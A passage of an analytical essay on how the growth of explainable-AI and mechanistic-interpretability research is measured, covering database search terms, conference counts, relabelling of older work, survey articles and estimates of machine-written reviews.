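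Jacovi's method favours papers that use the field's label. A paper containing the phrase "explainable AI (XAI)" meets the two-keyword rule with that phrase alone, whereas one on saliency maps needs a second term from the list. The method also follows citations, which puts recent papers at a disadvantage because fewer others have cited them. The true rise in the last years before 2022 was therefore probably steeper than his collection shows. Jacovi acknowledges a bias toward computer science, influential papers and papers that use the label.

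Jacovi found that the collection grew over time, but most of the papers are in computer science, so that field determines the overall curve. When he removed computer science, relative growth was largest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Medicine grew exponentially, with jumps in the same three years, and the remaining fields still showed those jumps when he excluded medicine as well.

The 2016 jump is the least certain of the three. The literature outside computer science was still small, so a few extra papers could produce a large relative increase, and Jacovi treats 2016 as a possible outlier when he measures collaboration between fields. Excluding that year, he found a clear rise in the share of papers whose authors normally publish in different fields.

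### Medicine and other disciplines

Medicine mostly takes its XAI methods from computer science. In Jacovi's citation data, XAI papers in medicine cite XAI papers in computer science more often than the reverse. Computer science XAI papers also cite psychologists' work on explanation more often than psychologists cite theirs.

Of the 82 papers in the healthcare review, 44 appeared in computer-science outlets, 31 in interdisciplinary outlets that apply computing to healthcare, and only 7 in outlets that concentrate on healthcare. A count by type of journal would therefore find much less medical XAI than a count by subject.

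A similar spread occurred in engineering at about the same time. In the surrogate-modelling paper's Scopus data, few papers combined "surrogate model" with "interpretable" or "explainable" until around 2018, when growth in both combinations accelerated. The number of papers combining "surrogate model" with "simulations" grew steadily and more moderately over the same period. Researchers were thus adding questions about explanation to a topic that was already growing.

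### The steady rise at twelve conferences

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted explainable-AI papers published from 2014 to 2020 at twelve leading computer-science conferences, including AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL. On May 4, 2021, they searched DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and other companion papers left 494, of which they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model.

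Five of these papers date from 2014 and three from 2015. The annual count rose steadily from 2016, with a significant increase in 2018 that Nauta and colleagues compare with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' finding. Nauta and colleagues found the exponential growth that Adadi and Berrada reported only at some individual conferences, such as ACL and ICML. NeurIPS had the most papers overall, with especially large increases in 2018 and 2020.

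Part of this rise reflects the growth of the conferences. The five that Coakley and colleagues counted, all among the twelve, grew by about 26% a year. If XAI papers had grown at that rate from the 5 in 2014, there would have been about 77 in the seven years, rather than the actual 361. Chance could have made the 2014 count unusually low, but even a starting rate of 12 papers a year, about the highest compatible with a count of 5, would give only about 186. XAI therefore gained a larger share of the conference programmes, even though its rise was not exponential.

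Three differences in design explain most of the gap between this steady rise and the steeper database curves. The first is the choice of venues. A database count grows when a new journal, workshop or discipline takes up the subject, but a count of fixed conferences grows only when those conferences publish more papers on it. None of the twelve conferences appears under its own name among the ten largest sources in Sharma and colleagues' set, so much of the growth in Scopus happened elsewhere.

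Nauta and colleagues searched only titles, so they missed papers that mention explanation only in the abstract. But their search included the older word "interpretable", which makes the counts for the early years less dependent on how soon authors adopted the term "XAI". They still suggest that the low counts for 2014 and 2015 may partly reflect terms that were not yet in use.

Finally, the studies cover different years. Adadi and Berrada saw only the beginning of the rise, and Nauta and colleagues' data stop in 2020, when the steepest growth in Shrinivasa and colleagues' data was just starting. Nauta and colleagues also judged the shape of the growth from a seven-point chart, without a formal test. As the previous section showed, a short series is rarely enough to distinguish exponential growth from other kinds.

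The conference count is better evidence on research on explanation methods at the centre of the field, because people read each paper and the venues stayed the same. Jacovi's collection and the Scopus searches are better evidence of how widely researchers took up the subject. A steady rise at the leading conferences is compatible with a much faster rise across all disciplines.

### Proposed causes and their timing

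Santana and colleagues' history of XAI mentions most of the usual explanations for the rise: the release of LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Another explanation is the general growth of machine learning.

LIME and SHAP work with almost any model, so a hospital team could use them to explain an existing classifier without inventing a method. In Jacovi's collection, they are the two computer-science works that computer-science papers on XAI cite most, with 1.4% and 1.0% of the citations. Nauta and colleagues found 49 papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one. The number of such papers rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020, which fits reasonably well if researchers needed time to adopt the new tools. But citations can't show whether researchers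 would have written about something else without LIME or SHAP. The jump outside computer science in 2016, if it is real, came too early for SHAP to have caused it and left only months for LIME to have an effect.

DARPA's XAI programme could have raised the counts by paying for research or by popularising a name. Santana and colleagues say that the term gained worldwide acceptance from 2016, particularly through the programme. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use Gunning's definition of XAI as the starting point for their own, which is good evidence that the programme influenced the field's vocabulary. If popularising the name was its main effect, some of the apparent growth is work that researchers would have done anyway under another name.

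The influence of the General Data Protection Regulation is harder to date because it could have started at any of several points. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. In between, legal scholars argued over whether it gave people a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that it did not.

Jacovi's citation data are weak evidence about the regulation's influence. His percentages for citations from computer-science XAI papers to legal works could come from as few as 54 citations, with 44% going to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*. So few citations would suggest that legal scholarship had little direct influence. However, Semantic Scholar classifies a well-known paper on the EU rules and the "right to explanation" as mathematics, so the legal category misses some of the most relevant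 citations. Researchers can also respond to a law without citing legal scholarship.

General growth in AI publishing came first. Li and colleagues found that publication accelerated after 2015 in all five AI subfields they studied, and they attribute this to deep learning, larger datasets and open data. More AI papers would mean more papers on explaining AI, but XAI grew far faster than the conference programmes as a whole, as calculated above. Deep learning could still have driven the rise indirectly, because more people had a reason to ask for explanations as opaque models spread into medicine and finance. That demand could have arrived two or three years after the models did.

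These causes fall so close together that their dates cannot separate them. Suppose an analyst models the yearly number of papers, *n*(*t*), as

ln *n*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c*₁*L*(*t*) + *c*₂*S*(*t*) + *c*₃*D*(*t*) + *c*₄*G*(*t*)

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the general growth rate. *L*, *S*, *D* and *G* stand for LIME, SHAP, DARPA's programme and the regulation. Each is 0 before its event and 1 from that year on, and the *c* values measure the size of each effect. If the analyst dates both SHAP and the programme to 2017, *S* and *D* are identical in every year, so yearly data cannot show how much of the rise belongs to each. Dating the programme to 2016 instead makes *D* identical to *L*. The model also has six unknowns to estimate from Nauta and colleagues' seven yearly counts, which leaves almost nothing to check it against.

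The delay between an event and the papers published in response makes it even harder to tell what caused the rise. It can last from a few months to more than two years, so a rise in 2018 fits almost any event from 2015 to 2018. Researchers also proposed these causes after seeing the rise, so matching dates are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

Comparing groups of researchers would be more informative than plotting a single worldwide curve, because the causes did not affect everyone equally. If the regulation mattered most, output in Europe should have risen faster than elsewhere around 2018. If DARPA's money mattered most, papers that acknowledge its grants should account for much of the early growth. Shrinivasa and colleagues report that Celepkolu and colleagues identify the United States and China as the dominant contributors, but totals by country do not show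 when each country's output rose. Few researchers in China had DARPA funding or worked directly under EU law, so neither is likely to explain the output there, except by making the subject popular worldwide.

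## How the choice of search words moves the curve

A growth curve for explainable AI depends on the search words used to find the papers. Two measures of a search's quality are precision, the fraction of retrieved papers that are on the topic, and recall, the fraction of the topic's papers that the search retrieves. If researchers publish 200 papers on a topic in one year, and a search returns 100 papers, 80 of them on the topic, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

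If *T* is the true number of papers on the topic, *R* the recall and *P* the precision, then the number of papers retrieved is

*N* = *T* × *R* / *P*

because *P* × *N* and *R* × *T* both equal the number of relevant papers found. In the example, 200 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 100. If precision and recall stay constant, the curve has the wrong height but the right shape. The shape goes wrong when either of them changes over the years.

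Relabelling happens when more researchers use a particular name for work that already existed under other names, which raises the recall of a search for that name. If researchers publish 200 papers every year, and the share that use the searched name rises from 4% to 40%, then at 80% precision the count climbs from 10 to 100 without any extra research. Jacovi notes that the terminology of explainable AI is much newer than its research, and that authors have recently converged on a few keywords that make papers easier to find. The same search therefore probably has a higher recall for 2022 than for 2015.

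### "Explainable" and "interpretable" in the Web of Science

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science for several related phrases, each in quotation marks so that the words had to appear together. They do not give a count for every year, so some of the threshold dates below are ranges.

| Phrase | Papers per year | First year with 10 papers | First year with 50 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
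| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 2 in 2017, 22 in 2018, 934 in 2022, 1,274 in 2023, 1,963 in 2024 | 2018 | 2019–2022 |
| "interpretable machine learning" | 4 in 2014, about 33 in 2018, 960 in 2024 | 2015–2018 | 2019–2024 |
| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | 1 in 2019, 12 in 2020, 51 in 2023, 64 in 2024 | 2020 | 2021–2023 |
| "trustworthy artificial intelligence" | 13 in 2020, 58 in 2023, 76 in 2024 | 2020 | 2021–2023 |

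The 33 papers in 2018 come from a search for "interpretable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". Nearly all of them must have used the second phrase, since the first returned only one paper as late as 2019.

The explainable-AI series has a clear take-off in 2018, when the count rose elevenfold in a year. The phrase had already appeared in one paper a year from 2004 to 2006. Nauta and colleagues credit the term to van Lent and colleagues, who may have written one of these early papers. Dating the take-off by the first appearance of the phrase would put it in 2004, 14 years before the rise.

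"Interpretable machine learning" has no comparable jump. Its count grew by about 69% a year from 2014 to 2018 and by about 75% a year from 2018 to 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe growth in the "interpretable" phrases as slow until 2018 and faster afterwards, which is true of the number of papers added each year, but the percentage growth rate hardly changed. Because the series starts from only 4 papers, the true rate before 2018 could have been anywhere from about 34% to 134% a year. A modest change in 2018 is therefore still possible, but the series does not support a firm take-off date.

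Searching for "interpretable machine learning" also finds 15 times as many papers for 2024 as searching for "interpretable artificial intelligence", which finds 64. Comparing "explainable artificial intelligence" with the matching phrase "interpretable artificial intelligence" could therefore make interpretability look like a tiny subject that took off in 2020 at the earliest.

### Exclusion and broadness

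Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two kinds of error when they searched for mechanistic interpretability. "Exclusion", or low recall, occurs when a search misses papers about a network's internals that don't use the name, because some authors do not know it and others were using methods such as probing before it existed. "Broadness", or low precision, occurs when a search returns papers on mechanisms in biology, physics or engineering that have nothing to do with neural networks.

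In the Web of Science, the main problem was that searches missed relevant papers. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 papers for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, results that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged accurate but sparse. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers for 2023 and 27 for 2024 at just five AI conferences. The Web of Science count may be lower partly because the database leaves out some proceedings, but the search clearly missed much of the field. A similar search, combining "mechanistic interpretation" with "machine learning", returned only 5 papers for 2024.

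These small counts are also not entirely consistent. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 23 papers in 2024 for two different searches, and 24 results in total for the phrase on April 17, 2025, although the three yearly counts add up to 35. The safest conclusion is that the Web of Science listed a few dozen papers under this name when it already listed thousands on explainable AI.

The main problem with the PubMed search was that it was too broad. Most results concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine. For example, one study combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Adding "machine learning" to the search would not exclude such a paper, because it uses machine learning. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka left PubMed out of their analysis because they would have had to check the results by hand.

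For their main chart, they tried three searches in Scopus. "Mechanistic interpretability" alone returned too many unrelated papers, and adding "neural networks" excluded too many relevant ones. They settled on adding "machine learning" and plotted the results with and without it. They link the growth since 2020 to the term being introduced for neural networks, and attribute the gap between the two curves to how broad the term is.

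That explanation of the gap is probably incomplete. Adding a condition to a search can only remove papers, and it removes relevant papers as well as irrelevant ones. An abstract on induction heads might mention "transformers" and "language models" but never "machine learning", so the stricter search would miss it. Reading a sample of the removed papers would show how much of the gap comes from relevant ones.

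Unrelated papers on biological mechanisms appear every year, whether or not the AI topic is growing, so including them makes growth look slower. If a search picks up 10 such papers a year, a tenfold rise in relevant papers from 10 to 100 looks like a 5.5-fold rise from 20 to 110. Unrelated papers can also make a field look older. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search found isolated papers from 2010 onward, which are probably not about the field that got its name in 2020. Missing relevant papers makes growth look faster if the share missed shrinks over time, as it does when authors gradually adopt the field's name.

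### Titles, abstracts, keywords and wildcards

Analysts also have to choose which part of the record to search. In *Multiplex coupling* (2026), Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano searched only titles in Scopus, for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI". They limited the search to English-language journal articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 3,629, the earliest from 2017.

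A title search usually has high precision, because authors use the title for their main subject. It misses many papers in which explanation is secondary, such as a study that predicts a disease and uses SHAP to show which symptoms influenced the prediction. It may also date the rise too late, since a term can appear in abstracts for some time before authors consider it familiar enough for a title.

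*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider search of titles and abstracts in Scopus, refined over three months with a professional librarian. The search uses wildcards, which match any ending of a word, so "explainab\*" covers both "explainable" and "explainability". It accepts this stem, or the stems of "understandable", "interpretable" and "transparent", within one word of "AI", "machine learning" or a similar term. It also accepts "XAI" alone. After the team excluded reviews and papers not in English, 18,254 papers remained.

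| Study | Scopus search | Documents covered | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aria and colleagues | Three forms of the name, in titles only | English journal articles, 2015–2025 | 3,629 |
| Sharma and colleagues | "Explainable AI" or "explainable artificial intelligence" | 2004–2023 | 4,781 |
| Suh and colleagues | Wildcards for four adjectives near "AI" or "machine learning", or "XAI", in titles and abstracts | English papers and preprints from about a decade, without reviews | 18,254 |
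| *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* | "Machine learning" and "interpretable", anywhere in titles, abstracts and keywords | 2025 only | About 8,000 |

The search words account for only part of the fivefold difference between the first and third rows. Aria and colleagues left out conference papers and preprints, and preprints alone make up 24% of Suh and colleagues' set. Their Scopus data start in 2017, which also steepens the curve in the years when the name was spreading.

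A keyword search can miss relevant papers. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) reviewed 67 articles on explaining models that forecast how a running business process will continue. Judging by their keywords, only 31 (46%) aimed to contribute directly to explainable AI. A search for the field's name among the keywords might therefore have missed about half of the articles, even though all 67 concern explanation or interpretation. The articles also used both "Explainable AI" and "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", so a search for one exact phrase would have missed more of them. Aria and colleagues had the same difficulty with a larger collection, which still had 19,227 different keywords after they standardised them using 1,851 groups of synonyms.

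The choice of search terms can also change how large a discipline's share of research appears to be. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) reports that a general Scopus search returned 2,285 documents, and that adding medical terms reduced this to 720. The review concludes that about 30% of research on explainable AI is medical, but that percentage depends on which medical terms the reviewers chose, and a longer list of them would raise it.

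Precision depends on how the topic is defined as well as on the search words. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* kept only 3% of the articles found, because it covered only empirical studies with users. Many of the rejected articles were probably about explainable AI in a wider sense. Nauta and colleagues, who wanted papers on explanation methods, kept 73% of the main conference papers from their title search. Jacovi's two-keyword rule reached 99% precision under a broader definition.

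Suh and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the wildcard search. They read the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of test with people and found 16 off topic, a precision of 94%. These 16 were still about explainable AI, since they were mostly reviews, philosophical arguments and summaries of students' work. However, the 253 papers were not a random sample, and papers that mention tests with people may be more clearly on topic than the rest.

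### What "XAI" matches

A search for "XAI" could return a study of the coastline of Xai-Xai, a city in Mozambique. Since 2023, it could also return papers that mention xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok.

Santana and colleagues measured public interest in the topic of explainable AI with Google Trends, which rates a search's popularity from 0 to 100 relative to its peak. Interest reached about 20 to 25 by mid-2023 and about 90 to 100 in 2025. The fastest-rising related searches included "XAI Musk", "Grok", "XAI crypto" and "XAI token", so much of the apparent rise was probably about Elon Musk's company xAI or a cryptocurrency. Santana and colleagues recommend less ambiguous phrases such as "explainable AI".

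The same confusion can affect scholarly databases, because searches normally ignore capital letters. Both Aria and colleagues and Suh and colleagues accept "XAI" without a second term, so their searches could match a paper that names xAI as the maker of Grok. Such papers can only appear from 2023 onward, so they would add to the growth at the end of the curve, though they are probably few compared with the thousands of papers on explainable AI each year. An analyst could measure the effect by reading recent results that contain "XAI" but no word beginning with "explain".

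### Which word leads in Scopus

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* gives a contradictory account of its Scopus counts for 2014 to 2025. It reports that "machine learning" combined with "interpretable" grew fastest and reached 8,097 papers in 2025, closely followed by "interpretability" with 7,767. But it also reports that "explainable" grew substantially faster than "interpretable" and overtook it in 2022. If "explainable" has led since 2022, it should have had more than 8,097 papers in 2025. The paper's list of search terms also includes "explainable" but not "interpretability".

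The labels are most likely swapped in the paper, so that "explainable" had 8,097 papers and "interpretable" had 7,767. All the statements about growth would then agree. Alternatively, "interpretability" may be a slip for "explainable", in which case "interpretable" still led in 2025 and the statement about 2022 is wrong. A gap of 4% is almost invisible on the chart's logarithmic scale, so such a mistake would be easy to make. Running the two searches again for 2025 would show which explanation is right.

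Under either reading, "explainable" and "interpretable" had nearly equal counts in Scopus, whereas in the Web of Science "explainable artificial intelligence" had twice as many papers as "interpretable machine learning" in 2024. Much of this difference probably comes from how the searches match words. The Scopus search accepts a paper with "machine learning" in one sentence and "interpretable" in another. This loose matching adds more papers to the "interpretable" count because the word is common across the sciences. A chemist may use it for a spectrum or a coefficient, whereas few authors use "explainable" outside AI.

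The size of the counts fits this explanation. If "interpretable machine learning" kept growing at 75%, the Web of Science would list about 1,700 papers for 2025, while the looser Scopus search returned more than four times as many. Some of that gap comes from the different database. The surrogate-modelling paper describes its counts as approximate because they miss papers that use other terms, such as "metamodel" for "surrogate model".

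### The argument that the surge was relabelling

These differences raise the possibility that much of the rise in explainable AI came from new names for existing work. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers studied how to explain AI systems long before 2017.
2. They mostly did so without using the term "explainable AI".
3. From about 2017, researchers who were continuing this work began to use the term.
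4. Database searches find papers by their words.

It follows that part of the increase in the counts is a change of name.

The first premise is well supported. Expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which recommended treatments for infections, applied rules that people had written. Santana and colleagues point out that a user could trace such a system's reasoning through its rules. In the 1990s, researchers worked on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, were in use for deep networks by 2013. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* introduced them for these networks and is among the computer-science works that Jacovi's computer-science papers cite most, with 0.6% of the citations.

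The Web of Science counts support the second premise, since the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" appeared in only two papers in 2017. The fourth premise applies to every search described here, although Jacovi and Nauta et al. reduced its effect by adding older terms and checking papers by hand.

The third premise is the weakest. Jacovi describes authors converging on common keywords, but this is indirect evidence for the premise, because new researchers could have caused the convergence as easily as established ones. The fuzzy-logic researchers are better evidence, since many of them had already worked on readable systems. But they wrote only about a third of the few hundred early papers, so they cannot account for the thousands that followed.

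Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that relabelling caused some of the growth. For it to have caused most of the growth, researchers in the early 2010s would have to have been publishing on explanation at close to today's rate. The available counts suggest they were not. Nauta and colleagues kept only five papers from 2014, even though their search covered the older word "interpretable". Their search would still have missed some older work, such as papers on "visualizing" networks.

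Use of the older phrase, "interpretable machine learning", also grew, from about 33 papers in 2018 to 960 in 2024. It should have declined if authors had simply switched from "interpretable" to "explainable". Adding the Web of Science counts for the "explainable" and "interpretable" phrases cancels out any switching between them. The combined total rose about 54-fold from 2018 to 2024, compared with 89-fold for "explainable artificial intelligence" alone. Papers that use both phrases count twice in this total, but double counting is unlikely to have produced such a rise if actual growth was close to zero.

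### New methods and new users

The main reply to the relabelling argument is that the field gained new methods, and people who had not worked on explanation before. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (which produces heatmaps from image classifiers) all date from 2016 or 2017, so a paper that applies one of them could not have appeared earlier under another name. Expert-system explanations would not have served the same purpose, because they report rules that people wrote, and a deep network has no such rules.

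Aria and colleagues' analysis supports this reply. They sorted 3,488 articles from their Scopus collection into 22 groups by the works the articles cite. One group of 434 articles draws on Grad-CAM and related work on image networks, another of 380 on tree-based models such as random forests, and a third of 284 on LIME and SHAP. Methods from the first two groups spread into research on brain tumours, plant diseases, remote sensing and financial fraud. None of the 22 groups centres on expert systems or rule extraction. If researchers had relabelled such work, it should be in the collection, because every article there has the new name in its title.

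This evidence has limits. Only 20 of the 50 links that Aria and colleagues found between groups and subjects persisted when they changed a setting of the method. Authors who adopt a new name may also adopt its standard references, so relabelled work could cite LIME and SHAP too. Some of the new users may have been doing similar research already. A medical team that trained a random forest in 2013 and ranked its variables by importance would probably add a SHAP chart today and call the same kind of study explainable AI.

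Several tests would help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Expected if relabelling dominates | Expected if new work dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of AI papers from each year, which people classify by reading them | The share on explanation hardly changes | The share rises along with the search counts |
| Yearly counts for older terms such as "rule extraction" | They fall as "explainable AI" rises | They hold steady or rise |
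| Earlier papers by authors who adopted the name in 2018 or 2019 | Many already concerned explanation | Most concerned other subjects |

The first test is the most reliable, because readers would judge each paper by its content. It would take a lot of reading but is feasible. If explanation made up 0.5% of AI papers in 2014 and 5% in 2022, samples of 2,000 papers from each year would contain about 10 and 100 relevant papers, a difference far too large to be chance. The second test is quick but ambiguous, since a method can go out of fashion without anyone renaming it. The third would identify the researchers involved, and so also show how much of the growth came from people new to the subject.

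## Survey articles as a sign of growth

A field's name can spread without any extra research, so analysts also look at survey articles, which summarise and organise other people's research on a topic. A survey's authors choose what to include. In a systematic review, they do so under stated rules, giving their question, databases, search words and criteria for keeping or rejecting each paper. A review of reviews covers surveys or systematic reviews instead of original studies. Some researchers call it a meta-survey, and others call it a tertiary review, usually when it covers only systematic reviews.

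People mostly agree on which papers are surveys. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) independently labelled 200 computer-science papers from arXiv as reviews or not, using only titles and abstracts. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had picked the papers by telltale words such as "survey" or "experimental", so agreement might be lower on papers without such words.

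A rise in surveys suggests that a field has formed, because a survey needs readers who want a summary and a body of work large enough to need one, such as several hundred papers rather than ten. Surveys also sort methods into types and give later authors a common set of references, which adds to the coherence that Rotolo and colleagues list among the attributes of an emerging technology. The number of surveys can be misleading, though, because it also depends on how many people want to write one, and a survey needs no experiment or new method.

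### Five sets of surveys on explainable AI

At least five groups have reviewed the surveys on explainable AI. Vilone and Longo did so in 2020 as part of a broad systematic review. In 2021, another group did so in a taxonomy of explanation methods, and Saeed and Omlin published *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a meta-survey of the field's open problems. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and another tertiary review from May 2024 cover only systematic reviews.

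| Review | Size of the set | How the reviewers chose it | Latest surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilone and Longo | 53 surveys | Systematic search on XAI in general; they kept some short and narrow surveys | 2020 |
| Taxonomy of 2021 | Over 70 surveys, more than 50 of them described | First 300 Google Scholar results for each search, then reference lists; they dropped narrow or rarely cited surveys | Early 2021 |
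| Saeed and Omlin | 58 papers, 50 of them surveys | Eight databases, including arXiv; each paper had to discuss challenges or research directions | February 16, 2021 |
| *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | 40 systematic reviews | Five databases; each review had to examine XAI methods in detail | December 2022 |
| Tertiary review of May 2024 | 29 systematic reviews | ACM, IEEE and ScienceDirect databases | May 2023 |

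These totals add up to more than 220, but the sum is not a count of existing surveys because the same survey can appear in several sets. Vilone and Longo's review is itself one of the surveys in the 2021 taxonomy. The sets also differ in what they include. For example, a survey that discusses no open problems could enter the taxonomy but not Saeed and Omlin's collection. The largest set gives a safe minimum of about 70 surveys by early 2021.

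Comparing the reference lists would give a better estimate of the total number of surveys. If two groups independently collect *n*₁ and *n*₂ surveys, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Saeed and Omlin's 50 surveys and the taxonomy's 50 or so come from about the same period. An overlap of 25 would suggest about 100 surveys in all, and an overlap of 40 about 63. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups were more likely to find well-known surveys, which increases the overlap.

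The searches also had low precision and missed many reviews. The team that analysed the 40 systematic reviews started with 197 different articles and kept only 51 after reading titles and abstracts. Many of the others used the right words but had little to do with XAI methods. The team then found 27 more reviews that met the same criteria by checking reference lists, but listed these without analysing them. The database search had therefore found at most 65% of the reviews they knew of by the end.

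### When the explainable-AI surveys appeared

Saeed and Omlin give the clearest dates. Their set has 4 papers from 2017, 12 from 2018, 10 from 2019, 22 from 2020 and 10 from the first 47 days of 2021. The drop in 2019 is too small to mean anything. The tripling in 2018 matches the take-off date supported by the Scopus counts, but it is uncertain because the yearly figures include the eight papers that are not surveys. If all eight came from 2017 and 2018, they would be half of the papers for those years.

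The other sets also show surveys becoming more common, but they do not date the start any better. Most surveys in the 2021 taxonomy are from 2019 or later. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* shows a rapid increase in systematic reviews, and its chart greys out 2023 because the search ended in December 2022. The 29 reviews in the other tertiary review date from 2019 onward, so they give no information about earlier years.

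Surveys of explainable AI were already appearing when few authors had used the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence". Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey discusses 381 papers, most of which must have used other words. The early surveys therefore suggest that much of the research already existed. Their dates show when researchers began to treat scattered work as one field, which can happen before the number of papers rises.

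### The first surveys of mechanistic interpretability

At least three surveys of mechanistic interpretability appeared in 2024. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes two others as concurrent, one by Bereska and Gavves and one by Ferrando and colleagues. Both cover the field technique by technique, and Bereska and Gavves pay particular attention to AI safety. Rai and colleagues organise theirs by research task, as a guide for newcomers. Later overviews include those by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) and Sawant and Krejčí (2026).

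The 2024 date holds only for surveys that use the term "mechanistic interpretability". Räuker and colleagues' survey of research on the inner structures of neural networks, which Rai and colleagues cite, dates from 2023. Rai and colleagues use the term for any work that seeks to describe a model's internals, including older methods such as probing. The first surveys of both fields thus included work done under other labels.

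| | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the name | 2004 | 2020 |
| First surveys | 2016 or 2017 | 2024 |
| Gap | 12 or 13 years | 4 years |
| Web of Science papers using the name | 22 in 2018 | 23 in 2024 |

Gleicher's 2016 survey covered what users of explanations need, and Biran and Cotton published a short general survey in 2017. Counting from the first use of each field's name makes mechanistic interpretability look three times as fast as explainable AI at producing a survey, but this is misleading, because most of the 12 or 13 years that explainable AI took passed before its name caught on.

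The last row of the table is a fairer comparison. In each field, several surveys appeared in a year when the Web of Science listed about two dozen papers under the field's name, which puts mechanistic interpretability about six years behind explainable AI. The two counts, 22 and 23, are so close partly by luck, since the database misses much of the work on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers may also have become quicker to write surveys by 2024. If so, the newer field was less developed when its first surveys came out, and the real lag is longer than six years.

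### Surveys that raise the count without a growing field

Later papers often cite a survey in place of the many studies it covers, so surveys can collect a lot of citations. This gives authors a reason to write surveys even when a field does not need another one, but there is little direct evidence that it has inflated the counts. *Bye-Bye Junk Reviews?* (root, 2025) connects machine-written reviews with citation schemes, but it is an anonymous forum post and therefore weak evidence. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites research by Abalkina that found an increase in preprints submitted to raise citations, though her finding concerns preprints in general.

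Preprints of this kind cannot explain most of the early rise in XAI surveys. Of Saeed and Omlin's 58 papers, 46 appeared in journals, conference proceedings or books, and 12 were on arXiv alone. But journals also benefit from articles that attract citations, so publication does not remove the incentive.

Some surveys in these fields overlap. Rai and colleagues used a table to distinguish their survey from three others on similar subjects. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* was written in the belief that it was the first article to combine existing reviews of the field, and Saeed and Omlin's meta-survey was found only during final editing, more than two years after it appeared. When several groups independently write the same kind of survey, that is good evidence that they all saw a need for one. But ten overlapping surveys do not show that a field is ten times as large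 as a field with one. The first few surveys are therefore more useful for dating a field than the total number.

Language models make the later counts harder to interpret. Elazar and Antoniak used two methods to estimate how many computer-science papers on arXiv had machine-written text, mostly from titles and abstracts. Alpha estimates the share for a whole group of papers from the adjectives in them. It wrongly put the share at 13.1% for reviews from 2020 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, so they corrected the later estimates for this error. Pangram, a commercial detector, judges each paper separately and flagged none of the papers from those years.

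| Estimated share of machine-written papers | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Alpha | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Alpha | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

"Reviews" here includes surveys and position papers, which argue for a point of view. If the number of reviews on a topic had doubled from 100 in 2023 to 200 in 2025, and these estimates applied to it, the number that people wrote themselves would have risen by 22% by Pangram's figures, from about 93 to 113, and by 65% by Alpha's. Either method would remove a large part of the apparent growth.

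An author may have read the literature and used a language model only for the wording, so a machine-written abstract doesn't make a survey worthless. The estimates cover all of computer science, and the share of machine-written abstracts in either field could differ. The estimates matter more for mechanistic interpretability, whose surveys date mainly from 2024 onward. Saeed and Omlin finished their search in February 2021, so language models probably had almost no influence on the surveys they counted.

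### arXiv's rule on survey and position papers

arXiv changed how it handles these papers on October 31, 2025. Under the practice that it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), authors can submit a review, survey or position paper to the computer-science category only after a journal or conference has accepted it and it has passed peer review. The Decoder reports that authors must provide proof of acceptance, and that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. The rule does not cover ordinary research papers. 404 Media had to correct an article that gave the impression that arXiv no longer accepted any computer-science papers still under peer review.

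arXiv presented this as a change in moderation practice, not in policy. Its page *Policies for specific content types* lists what it usually accepts and refuses, and survey articles are on neither list. Opinion pieces are among the things it usually refuses, but it accepts books that contain current reviews of interest to researchers. Elazar and Antoniak call the new practice a de facto policy change. For anyone counting surveys, that is the more useful description, because arXiv had been hosting unreviewed surveys for years.

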